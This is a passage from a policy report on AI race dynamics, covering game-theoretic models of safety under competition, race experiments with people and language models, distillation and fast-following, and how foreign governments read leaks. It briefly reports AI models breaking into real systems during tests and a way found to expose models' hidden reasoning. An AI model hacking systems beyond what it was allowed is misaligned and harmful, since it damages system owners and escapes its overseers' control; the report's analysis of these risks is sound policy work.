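A company can pass this test by never discovering the danger. OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that the company had underestimated its model before the July break-in, so its public and private assessments may have agreed and both been wrong. It therefore also matters whether a developer looks for dangers and lets outsiders look too. In September, Amodei and Altman promised evaluators the same access as employees. Evaluators with that access could compare what staff write to each other with what the company publishes, which is a strong reason to give them full access and to worry that they have less.

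Voluntary promises need the same scrutiny. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document for a British tobacco company shows that the industry knew its voluntary agreements didn't work. It promoted them anyway to head off binding rules and gain access to governments. Nobody has produced a similar document about the White House accord of September 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for binding rules. OpenAI's record is more mixed. Altman asked for regulation in 2023, but according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by May 2025 he was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The company has also worked against mandatory audits in some states.

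### An industry that warns about itself

For more than forty years, no major American cigarette maker publicly agreed that its product caused cancer. Liggett, the smallest of them, was the first to do so, in 1997, when it was short of money and wanted to settle its lawsuits. In AI, by contrast, two leading companies have described the dangers of their own products, and their chief executives have endorsed the idea of slowing down.

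Part of the explanation is probably conviction, since several founders of these companies worried about AI before starting them. Part of it is commercial. A warning about a model's hacking ability also advertises the model, so an AI company can gain from exaggerating a danger. Tobacco companies never could, because a higher cancer risk doesn't make a cigarette more appealing.

So the test also has to catch manufactured alarm. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge project to build general AI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. According to Transformer, one official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". If that is right, the alarm was manufactured. The July break-in is much harder to dismiss as a sales pitch, because the victim reported it first, without knowing whose models were responsible.

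The split also exists within single companies. Brockman helped launch a super PAC for candidates who favour AI development, and on 30 November 2026 he joined Altman in calling for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind, or he may think a global limit is compatible with light domestic regulation. The public can't tell which, just as smokers in 1954 couldn't tell what the tobacco companies' chemists thought. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI could help if it gets far enough for the court to order the release of internal documents.

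## Safety choices when rivals learn who is ahead

A document that shows the public what an AI company privately thought of its model also shows competitors how good the model is. Game theorists have tried to work out how competitors would respond. They specify what each side wants and knows, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side could do better by changing only its own. These models are too simple to forecast anything, but they help identify when news about a rival's capability would make a developer less careful.

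### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that later ones often build on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

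A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Being reckless helps a team more when µ, the upper limit on capability, is small. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point rarely changes the winner. If they range from 0 to 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions will beat any rival that keeps all of its own.

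Armstrong and his co-authors compared three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everybody knows everybody's. They thought the first was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was to build.

Suppose n teams know nothing about who is ahead. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also makes the team's own AI riskier, which matters only if the team wins. Its chance of winning is about 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

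A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the biggest risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e. In both cases, s is capped at 1. When e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because a follower that dropped every precaution would then only draw level.

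The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams. The percentages are original calculations from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information about capabilities increases the danger. That is true compared with complete ignorance, which is the safest situation in every row. But AI developers already know a good deal about their own models when a leak or an official report comes out, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. There, publicity can increase the danger, reduce it or make no difference.

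A single piece of news can also matter much more than the averages show. In the first row, a stronger team that knows only its own capability of 1.6 chooses s = 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If both teams then learn that the rival is at 1.5, the leader's margin is only 0.1, so it cuts s to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If they instead learn that the rival is at 0.6, the leader takes full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

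Making capabilities public does relatively more harm as µ grows. If teams know only their own capability, a dangerous outcome requires both to be weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/µ². If they also know each other's, it only requires their capabilities to be close, and the chance of that falls more slowly, as 1/µ.

### When the better team can lose

In that model the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added some in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology. Each has a capability x and chooses its safety s, and its performance is k = x − s. The chance that state i beats state j is:

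P(i wins) = exp(m·k_i) / (exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j))

The decisiveness parameter, m, sets how reliably a small performance lead leads to victory. At m = 0, both sides are equally likely to win regardless of performance. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 60% chance of winning at m = 2 and an 88% chance at m = 10. When m is infinite, the better performer always wins, as in the older model.

State i's expected payoff is:

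s_i · P(i wins) + (1 − η) · s_j · P(j wins)

Here η stands for enmity, which was written e earlier. The first term is the chance that the state wins and its technology works. The second is the chance that the rival wins and its technology works, multiplied by the value of that outcome to the state.

The main result is that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public knowledge was safer when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above that.

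Disclosing capabilities is most dangerous when it shows that two states are tied. Each can then raise its chance of winning by about m/4 for each unit of safety it gives up. If m is small, this gain is hardly worth the extra risk, so tied states become much more careful as m falls. A state that knows only its own capability can't tell whether it is tied, and its choice of safety level depends less on m.

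Publicity doesn't always increase risk, even when decisiveness is high. With µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* put the risk at about 49% with or without publicity when the better performer always wins. In the last row of the table above, publicity lowers the risk under that same condition.

#### A worked example

The following numbers are an original calculation from the model and don't appear in the paper. They are simplest with η = 1, when a state gets nothing from its rival's success and its payoff is just s_i · P(i wins). Cutting safety by ε raises its chance of winning by ε · m · P(i wins) · P(j wins), and that extra chance is worth s_i. The cut costs ε · P(i wins), because the state's technology is riskier whenever it wins. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

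s_i = 1 / (m · P(j wins))

The state chooses s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The state takes less care when its rival is more likely to win.

Two equal states each win half the time, so each chooses a safety level of s = 2/m. Raising m from 4 to 10 lowers s from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 80%.

If m = 4 and one state's capability is 0.94 higher than its rival's, the leader chooses s = 1 and the follower about 0.33. The leader's extra safety reduces its advantage by 0.67, to a performance lead of about 0.27, so it wins 75% of the time. Both choices fit the formula, since 1/(4 × 0.25) = 1 and 1/(4 × 0.75) = 0.33. A disaster can happen only if the follower wins, so the risk is 0.25 × 0.67, or about 17%.

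| Decisiveness | Risk if the states are equal | Risk if one leads by 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 50% | 17% |
| m = 10 | 80% | 23% |

Disclosing a wide gap would therefore make this race much safer, while disclosing a tie would leave it at its most dangerous. But nobody knows how to convert a real lead, such as the eight months between a leading Chinese model and the American frontier, into units of x.

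#### How decisive the AI race is

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody knows which approach will work and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily and tested the bomb in 1945, even though Edward Teller and others had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The example can't show that decisiveness caused the spending and risk-taking, because the Second World War began in the same period and enmity rose too.

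Their other historical cases also fit their argument only loosely. They use South Africa's secret nuclear weapons to show that hiding capabilities can prevent a race between closely matched states. But they also write that South Africa's rivals didn't know how far behind they were, which suggests the gap was wide.

Frontier AI models are mostly improved versions of earlier ones, which suggests high decisiveness. The commercial race looks less decisive, because competitors usually catch up within months and sell their own models. A company that expects to stay in business whoever leads has less reason to cut corners than a government that expects the leader to gain a permanent military advantage. Each competitor acts on how decisive it believes the race is, even if it is wrong. Emery-Xu and his co-authors warned that hype about rapid, certain progress could add to the danger. A report that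 a rival's model is excellent at hacking could therefore have little effect on another company's safety work and still persuade a defence ministry to hurry.

### Followers who gamble

In the worked example, the follower chose less safety (0.33) than it would have in an even race (0.5), but its recklessness did little damage because it usually lost. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found a case where a follower's recklessness does much more damage. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far less capable, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it cuts corners to try to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

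So a bitter rival that is slightly behind can be more dangerous than one that is level, which is the opposite of the result in the worked example. Timing probably explains the difference. A follower that waits to make its technology safer may find that the leader has already finished, whereas the worked example has only one round and no option to wait.

Under these assumptions, the most dangerous thing to reveal to a hostile government is that it is behind but could still win. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, which seems to fit this case, although China already knows this from its spies. A leak that revealed a lead too large to close might instead discourage the follower.

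News about the gap can also affect whether rivals make a deal. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* studies pacts in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. Because the follower can threaten to resume racing if the leader stops sharing, a pact can work even when the leader can't credibly promise to pay the follower not to race. It also doesn't require perfect monitoring. Publishing capabilities could show two governments whether such a pact is feasible.

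Companies could also reduce enmity directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. The winner gives a share of its profits to good causes, so losing the race matters less. If both companies pledge half, and each thinks a dollar given away is worth 60 cents kept, enmity falls from 1 to about 0.63 by the paper's formula. A leader 0.3 ahead would then raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.48.

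Bova and colleagues found that companies would rarely want to withdraw from the pledge after learning each other's capabilities, and that more information often made joining more attractive. If so, a leak need not undermine such an agreement. The harder problem is enforcing the pledge, since a company with enormous profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### The race as an experiment

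These models assume that everyone calculates correctly, and people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simplified AI race online. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more that round. From the sixth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, and the company in front when it ended won a prize of 100 points.

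Each Unsafe choice increased a company's chance of a setback at the end, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only the winner, or both companies in a tie, faced this risk, and a setback wiped out everything the company had earned.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the data supported neither. People did not play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

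The rules may explain the first result. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice turns a shared prize of 50 into a prize of 100. The chance of a setback depends on the share of rounds played Unsafe, so that one choice carries only a 10% chance even in the 90% group. Playing Unsafe occasionally was therefore a good bet in every group.

The more interesting results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80–90% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe. This held in every version of the analysis.

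The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. For someone who had just played Safe against a Safe rival, each step of lead cut the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). For someone who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates instead link a bigger lead to slightly more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so their results don't show that one round's choice caused the next.

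The experiment can't show the effect of disclosure, because every participant could always see the rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk. A test of disclosure would have to hide that information from some pairs. The results do suggest how people behave once they know a rival is cutting corners on safety. They imply that if news leaked that one company had abandoned its safety tests, others could abandon theirs.

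Anthropic did the opposite in July 2026, when it reviewed its own tests in response to OpenAI's admission. But in the game, an Unsafe choice only showed that the rival was going faster, and any setback came after the race ended. OpenAI's admission also showed the damage, and Anthropic had reason to think its own tests could fail in the same way.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), which Han and Fernández Domingos also worked on, tested seven language models in the same game and in races with up to five players. An initial check of whether the models understood the game showed that some could recall the rules well but were poor at tracking the race and calculating expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing the format of its answers, could change its later choices even though the rules stayed the same.

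Models that played Unsafe about equally often could react very differently to a rival's choices or to being behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested. The experiment is a good reason not to use language models as stand-ins for executives or governments when studying a race.

### What the models leave out

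In the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. But in July 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests, before anyone had won the race. In a second version of the model, the loser's carelessness also counts, and the risk is higher because each state benefits less from its own precautions. By an original calculation from that version, two equal states with m = 4 and η = 1 would each choose safety levels of s = 0.25 instead of 0.5 if both sides' safety counted equally, and the risk would rise from 50% to 75%.

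The basic model also gives each state a fixed budget, so a state can go faster only by taking less care, but a government frightened by a leak can also spend more. The model assumes that when capabilities are public, each side knows the other's, whereas other developers learned about OpenAI's models from its admission without OpenAI learning about theirs.

#### More competitors

Emery-Xu's model has only two competitors, but a leak reaches every developer at once. *Racing to the Precipice* allows any number of teams. With public capabilities, maximum enmity between teams (e = 1), and capability and skimping on safety weighted equally (µ = 1), its formula gives a 67% risk of disaster for two teams and 83% for five, partly because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than skimping on safety (large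 µ), adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, divided a fixed pool of resources among different numbers of companies. When there were more companies, more of the pool went to speed, and the danger was greater once one of them succeeded. Above a critical number, companies kept racing even though each expected to be worse off if any of them succeeded. Giving every company more resources always brought success sooner, but whether it also increased the danger depended on the number of companies.

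#### Exposure that costs customers

The models above treat disclosure as news about capability. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, model something closer to information about danger. In each round, customers have a chance p of finding out that a company has ignored safety, in which case it earns nothing from them in that round. Apart from p, the standard payoffs are the ones that Fernández Domingos and Han used.

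Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earns 2.4 × (1 − p) in a round and Safe earns 1, so Unsafe is the better choice for that round unless p is above about 58%. Against an Unsafe rival, Safe is the better choice when p is above about 43%.

But exposure doesn't remove the final prize. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' short race, the prize is 10,000 points and a Safe company needs 100 rounds to reach it. An Unsafe company that beats a Safe one gets the equivalent of 150 points a round from the prize, before allowing for the risk of disaster, so losing 2.4 points from customers hardly matters. In their long race, which takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.015 points a round and customers matter far more. Exposure would therefore restrain a company that depends on sales much more than one that expects to win a huge prize soon.

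#### Shared safety methods

A disclosure can also teach other developers how to prevent the same accident. In the models, precautions always reduce performance by the same amount. If a published fix halved that loss, two equal states with m = 10 and η = 1 would choose s = 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the risk would fall from 80% to 60%, by this report's own calculation.

According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt them to go ahead, which can cancel some or all of the safety benefit. A published method for containing hacking agents might lead a developer to train a more dangerous agent.

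#### Beliefs about the danger

These models assume that everyone already knows how dangerous the technology is, which is perhaps their most serious limitation. A disclosure such as OpenAI's matters largely because people didn't know. A small change to the worked example, not found in any of the papers, shows how much this could matter.

Suppose two equal states, with m = 4 and η = 1, both believe that a system built with no precautions would cause a disaster half the time. Each gains about 0.5 and loses about 0.25 per unit of safety it gives up, so neither takes any precautions. But such a system would in fact always cause a disaster, so the real risk is 100%. If a disclosure convinces both states of this, each chooses s = 0.5, as in the original example, and the risk falls to 50%. Disclosing the danger therefore leads to restraint in the same model where news of a tie can lead to racing.

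The restraint depends on both states believing the news. If only one does, and each knows what the other thinks, the believing state chooses a safety level of about 0.33 and the other chooses about 0.04. The risk falls only to about 89%, and the believing state's chance of winning drops from 50% to 24%.

Disclosing a danger should therefore help more when rivals find the report hard to dismiss, as with the victim's own account of the July break-in.

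## How much a disclosure helps competitors catch up

In those race models, news about a leader can change how carefully a follower works, but it doesn't make the follower any better at building AI. In reality, followers can catch up cheaply by using a leader's products, published methods or leaked techniques, which is called fast-following. If disclosures make this much easier, they could speed up the race even when nobody panics.

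### What a competitor can learn

A competitor gains least from learning that a result is possible. Knowing roughly what it cost helps a bit more, because the competitor can then tell whether it can afford to try. Knowing which method worked helps more still, because it saves many failed experiments. Getting the model's weights, or a large collection of its outputs to train on, helps most.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information can do harm. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk even without details. For example, showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed in building one. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a bomb's blueprint or the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. By these definitions, proof that a result is possible is an idea hazard and a model's weights are a data hazard. A method could be either,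 since "they used reinforcement learning" is an idea and the training code is data.

| What a competitor learns | What it saves | Did the disclosures of March to August 2026 reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The result is possible | Doubt about whether to try | Yes, for autonomous hacking |
| Its rough cost | A badly sized investment | Hardly |
| The method | Failed experiments | Hardly, though the Claude Code leak showed how Anthropic had built a product |
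| The outputs or weights | Much of the training | No, apart from short descriptions of what the models did |

A description of the Hugging Face attack doesn't tell a rival how to train a model that could repeat it, and the few actions that a company describes in an incident report are almost useless as training data. Full transcripts might help. DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples of its R1 model's output, some 4 billion tokens (the fragments of words that models process), to pass on many of R1's skills to smaller models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Publishing in full all 141,006 test runs covered by Anthropic's July review would have given rivals about a sixth as many examples as DeepSeek used, each probably much longer.

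The main exception is a disclosure about a flaw in a developer's own defences. In August somebody found a way to see the reasoning that American models normally hide from users, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Publishing such a method before the companies had fixed the flaw would warn the public but also help rivals collect better training data.

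### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of how quickly AI developers catch up with the leader concern Chinese developers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts their average lag since 2023 at seven months. It combines many test results into one score for each model. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and counts how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that level, treating scores within one point as equal. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024, so the gap that month was 14 months. The smallest gap was four months.

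The scores are rough. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025, with a plausible range of 139.8 to 153.2. The bottom of that range is slightly below the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from January, and the top is above that of GPT-5, then the best American model. Averaging over three years reduces this error, but the average may no longer describe the current gap.

The measured lag also depends on the test. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a model 49 days older, in a broad ranking of text models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But in November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Chinese models were falling short of expectations, especially in cybersecurity. It cited an Epoch AI report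 that put one of them, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

All these figures are based on public release dates. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argued in December 2026 that American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months, making the real gap about nine months.

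### How much of the catching up is copying

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions to do this. By September, Anthropic alleged that five companies had sent more than 180 million messages in five months. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but it can see its own customers' accounts, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity.

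The best-known estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese companies catch up comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. According to ChinaTalk's account of the calculation, the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how AI abilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give America a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used the few experiments available, including the ones with DeepSeek's R1, to estimate that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the lag that Epoch observed.

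The inputs are uncertain, but suppose that every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months. The 6.5 months from distillation would then equal two doublings, or about four times the computing power. *Keeping up with the GPTs* also guessed that distillation was worth several times the computing power, but less than ten times. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because both estimates rely on experiments with R1.

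IFP's own report on automated AI research uses different numbers. It puts the American advantage in computing power at about ten times, says this enables a lead of about eight months, and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation might add another seven. By the same rule of 3.25 months per doubling, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of about 11 months, not 13. Copying of every kind would then shorten the lead by only about four months if the observed lag is seven months, or by two if the real lag is nine. So "about half a year" is a reasonable central guess for the value of distillation, but two months wouldn't be surprising.

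There are also reasons to think it's higher. Distillation is only one part of what ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after the cyclist who rides behind another to avoid the wind, and no part of it requires anyone to disclose a danger. A company that trails by a few months can also buy the leader's training data and practice environments once they get cheap, read about techniques that have already worked, or hear about them at parties.

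Distillation doesn't replace chips, because a company that can't afford to run a large model gets less out of copying one. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, the largest Qwen version scored 62% on a test of difficult science questions and the smallest scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1.

### Holding a model back

If followers depend on access to the leader's models, a delayed release also delays the copying. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding back each new model for an extra six months of safety testing. Chinese companies would then wait about six months longer to learn from each model, so the balance between the two countries might hardly change. By contrast, ChinaTalk argues that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink America's lead, though probably not eliminate it.

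A simplified version of the argument, which isn't ChinaTalk's own, shows where it stops working:

G = min(h + p, C)

G is the real gap between the leader's best model and the follower's. h is how long the leader holds a model before release, p is how far the follower trails the leader's public models, and C is the gap that the difference in computing power would produce without any copying. With the figures above, h is 2 months, p is 7 and C is 13, so the real gap is nine months. If the leader held models six months longer, h + p would rise to 15, but the gap would stop growing at 13, because a follower that far behind would do as well relying on its own research.

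The gap between Chinese models and the best American model would have grown by four months, to 13. But the public would see only the gap with the best American model on sale, which would be five months instead of seven. A politician comparing products would conclude that the delay had shortened America's lead.

The formula also explains why the argument doesn't help much against American competitors. A rival with as much computing power has a C close to zero. It doesn't need to copy, so a delay gives it time to sell its own product. That fits Amodei's complaint that Anthropic lost much of its lead by holding Mythos back.

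The argument also assumes that competitors copy only public models. IFP warns that AI companies can't currently stop a capable foreign government from stealing their weights, and such a theft could happen before a model's release.

The nearest thing to a test began in the autumn of 2026, when American companies made distillation harder by hiding more of their models' reasoning and looking for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap, then three to six months, could widen to as much as nine. But the American government had restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so a wider gap wouldn't show which measure had worked. Distillers may also find a way around the companies' measures, because hiding a model's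 reasoning doesn't hide the actions it takes on a customer's computer, which are useful for teaching another model to write software.

This somewhat favors restraint with dangerous models. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it lost sales, but it also kept others from training on the model's outputs.

### Does proof alone speed rivals up?

*Keeping up with the GPTs* describes "four minute mile" effects, in which laboratories put more effort into repeating a breakthrough once another laboratory has shown that it's possible. The name refers to the barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and several other runners broke soon after.

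The usual example is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI previewed it in September 2024, and several other companies had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only about a tenth as much computing power to train as o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch's essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks.

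It is hard to say how much o1 helped competitors catch up just by showing that a reasoning model could be built. DeepSeek showed its first reasoning model about ten weeks after o1, which is very little time to start from nothing. It had published a reinforcement learning method for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and it later used that method for R1. OpenAI had also disclosed that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so rivals had a general method as well as proof that such a model was possible.

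Protein folding is a slightly cleaner case. Late in 2020, Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier system. Seven months later, a small team of academics published RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90%. They knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design, but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it, because the full paper came out on the same day as theirs. Knowing the outline and that the approach worked got them most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but nobody tested how far a team could get knowing only that the problem could be solved.

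The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, but its spies had obtained the American design, so the case doesn't settle how much public disclosure helps competitors catch up.

Even learning a leader's full training method doesn't close the gap by itself. A company that learned one today might need three months for a new training run, while the leader kept improving. Epoch's essay also points out that leaders learn from their competitors, since they read DeepSeek's papers too. A leaked method would help most if it reached a rival with plenty of chips, which in 2026 mostly means another American company.

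A report that a system behaved dangerously gives rivals little information beyond what they will learn when the developer releases the system, and usually much less than they could collect by using it. At most they find out earlier, as they did in March when the leaked draft described Mythos. Leaked methods can save rivals months of experiments, and leaked weights would save them nearly all of the training.

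### When a claim redirects money

A disclosure that reveals no method can still lead a competitor to spend its money differently. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. An adversary could try countless things, and pointing to the most powerful one shortens the search, even if the idea was already public. He adds that clumsy attempts to hide an idea can backfire, because they suggest that it's valuable.

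DeepSeek may be the best example. In 2022 its leaders were considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design, and a source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, decided that language models were a good bet because of ChatGPT. If the source is right, the launch of ChatGPT led DeepSeek to become one of America's strongest competitors, and knowing how ChatGPT was built had very little to do with it.

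That claim comes from a single anonymous source, and ChatGPT was a product anybody could try, which is much more persuasive than an incident report. DeepSeek also hadn't chosen a direction yet. By 2026 every serious competitor had committed to large models, so the July disclosures could hardly have drawn many of them into the field. The disclosures could have shifted effort within it, particularly towards hacking agents, where Chinese models were still weak. We can't tell from Kimi K3 whether that happened, because Moonshot released it on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the break-in. A Chinese model that was suddenly much better at hacking than at everything else would be some evidence of such a shift.

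Blocking distillation could also change how rivals spend their money. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's main AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly in part to avoid angering the White House. He also argued that copying Claude could narrow the gap but never produce a lead. If American companies make distillation impossible, other Chinese developers may have to spend their money on developing models without it.

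## How foreign governments read a leak

A frightening disclosure can also lead a government to redirect its spending, and governments have far more money than a company like DeepSeek. Whether that happens depends on what officials conclude from the news, and they have sometimes drawn badly wrong conclusions from accurate facts.

### Why an admission of danger can sound like a lead

Suppose a Chinese official read the draft about Claude Mythos that Anthropic left exposed in March 2026. The draft's warning rested on the model's hacking ability, so an official who believed the warning would also have to believe the model had that ability.

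The official would also find the news more convincing because it came out as an admission of an accident. Companies constantly boast, but few would invent an accident that could get them sued. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the official starts out thinking there's a 30% chance that an American company has a model able to break into a business unaided. If companies with such a model boast of one 90% of the time and companies without one do so 60% of the time, a boast raises the official's estimate only to 39%. If companies with such a model admit to an accidental break-in 50% of the time and companies without one do so 5% of the time, an admission raises the estimate to 81%.

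An admission that a model is capable doesn't prove that its developer has a lead. To judge that, an official in Beijing has to compare the model with the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones. OpenAI's July admission mentioned an unreleased model more capable than its flagship, and nobody in Beijing could test it or know whether there were others.

Military planners tend to assume the worst about what they don't know, because they could lose a war by underestimating a rival but would only waste money by overestimating it. If a planner sees a 10% chance of a loss worth 100, and preparing costs 5, preparing is the better bet even though the danger probably isn't real. The rival's planners then see the preparations and do the same calculation.

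An official could also read the July break-in as proof that American companies can't control their own models, and therefore as a reason to isolate Chinese tests more carefully. A suspicious official might even think the alarm was a trick to make competitors slow down.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, an 84-kilogram satellite whose radio signal amateurs could pick up. A month later it launched Sputnik 2, which weighed about half a tonne and carried a dog. The launches are probably the best-documented case of a government concluding from a public event that its rival was ahead, although they weren't disclosures of danger in the sense used here, since the Soviets were showing off a success.

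Moscow announced in August 1957 that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and many Americans doubted it. The Sputnik satellites ended the doubt, because a rocket that can put half a tonne into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. That December, American intelligence agencies went further and estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles two or three years after deploying the first. The columnist Joseph Alsop forecast that by 1961 there would be 1,000 Soviet missiles and 70 American ones. People called the expected difference the missile gap.

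| Subject | What the launches showed | What many in Washington inferred | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The rocket could reach America | The same | The same |
| Numbers | Nothing | Hundreds of missiles within a few years | A handful of launch pads in 1961 |
| Readiness | Nothing | The Soviets could soon launch a surprise attack | Crews needed many hours to prepare each rocket |

A leak added to the alarm. The Gaither Report, written by a committee President Eisenhower had asked to study civil defence, warned in November 1957 that a Soviet missile attack could be a critical threat by 1959 or 1960. It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years. Eisenhower refused to publish it, but the Washington Post described its contents on 20 December. He had reason to doubt the worst estimates because American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union,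 but he couldn't tell the public this without admitting to the flights.

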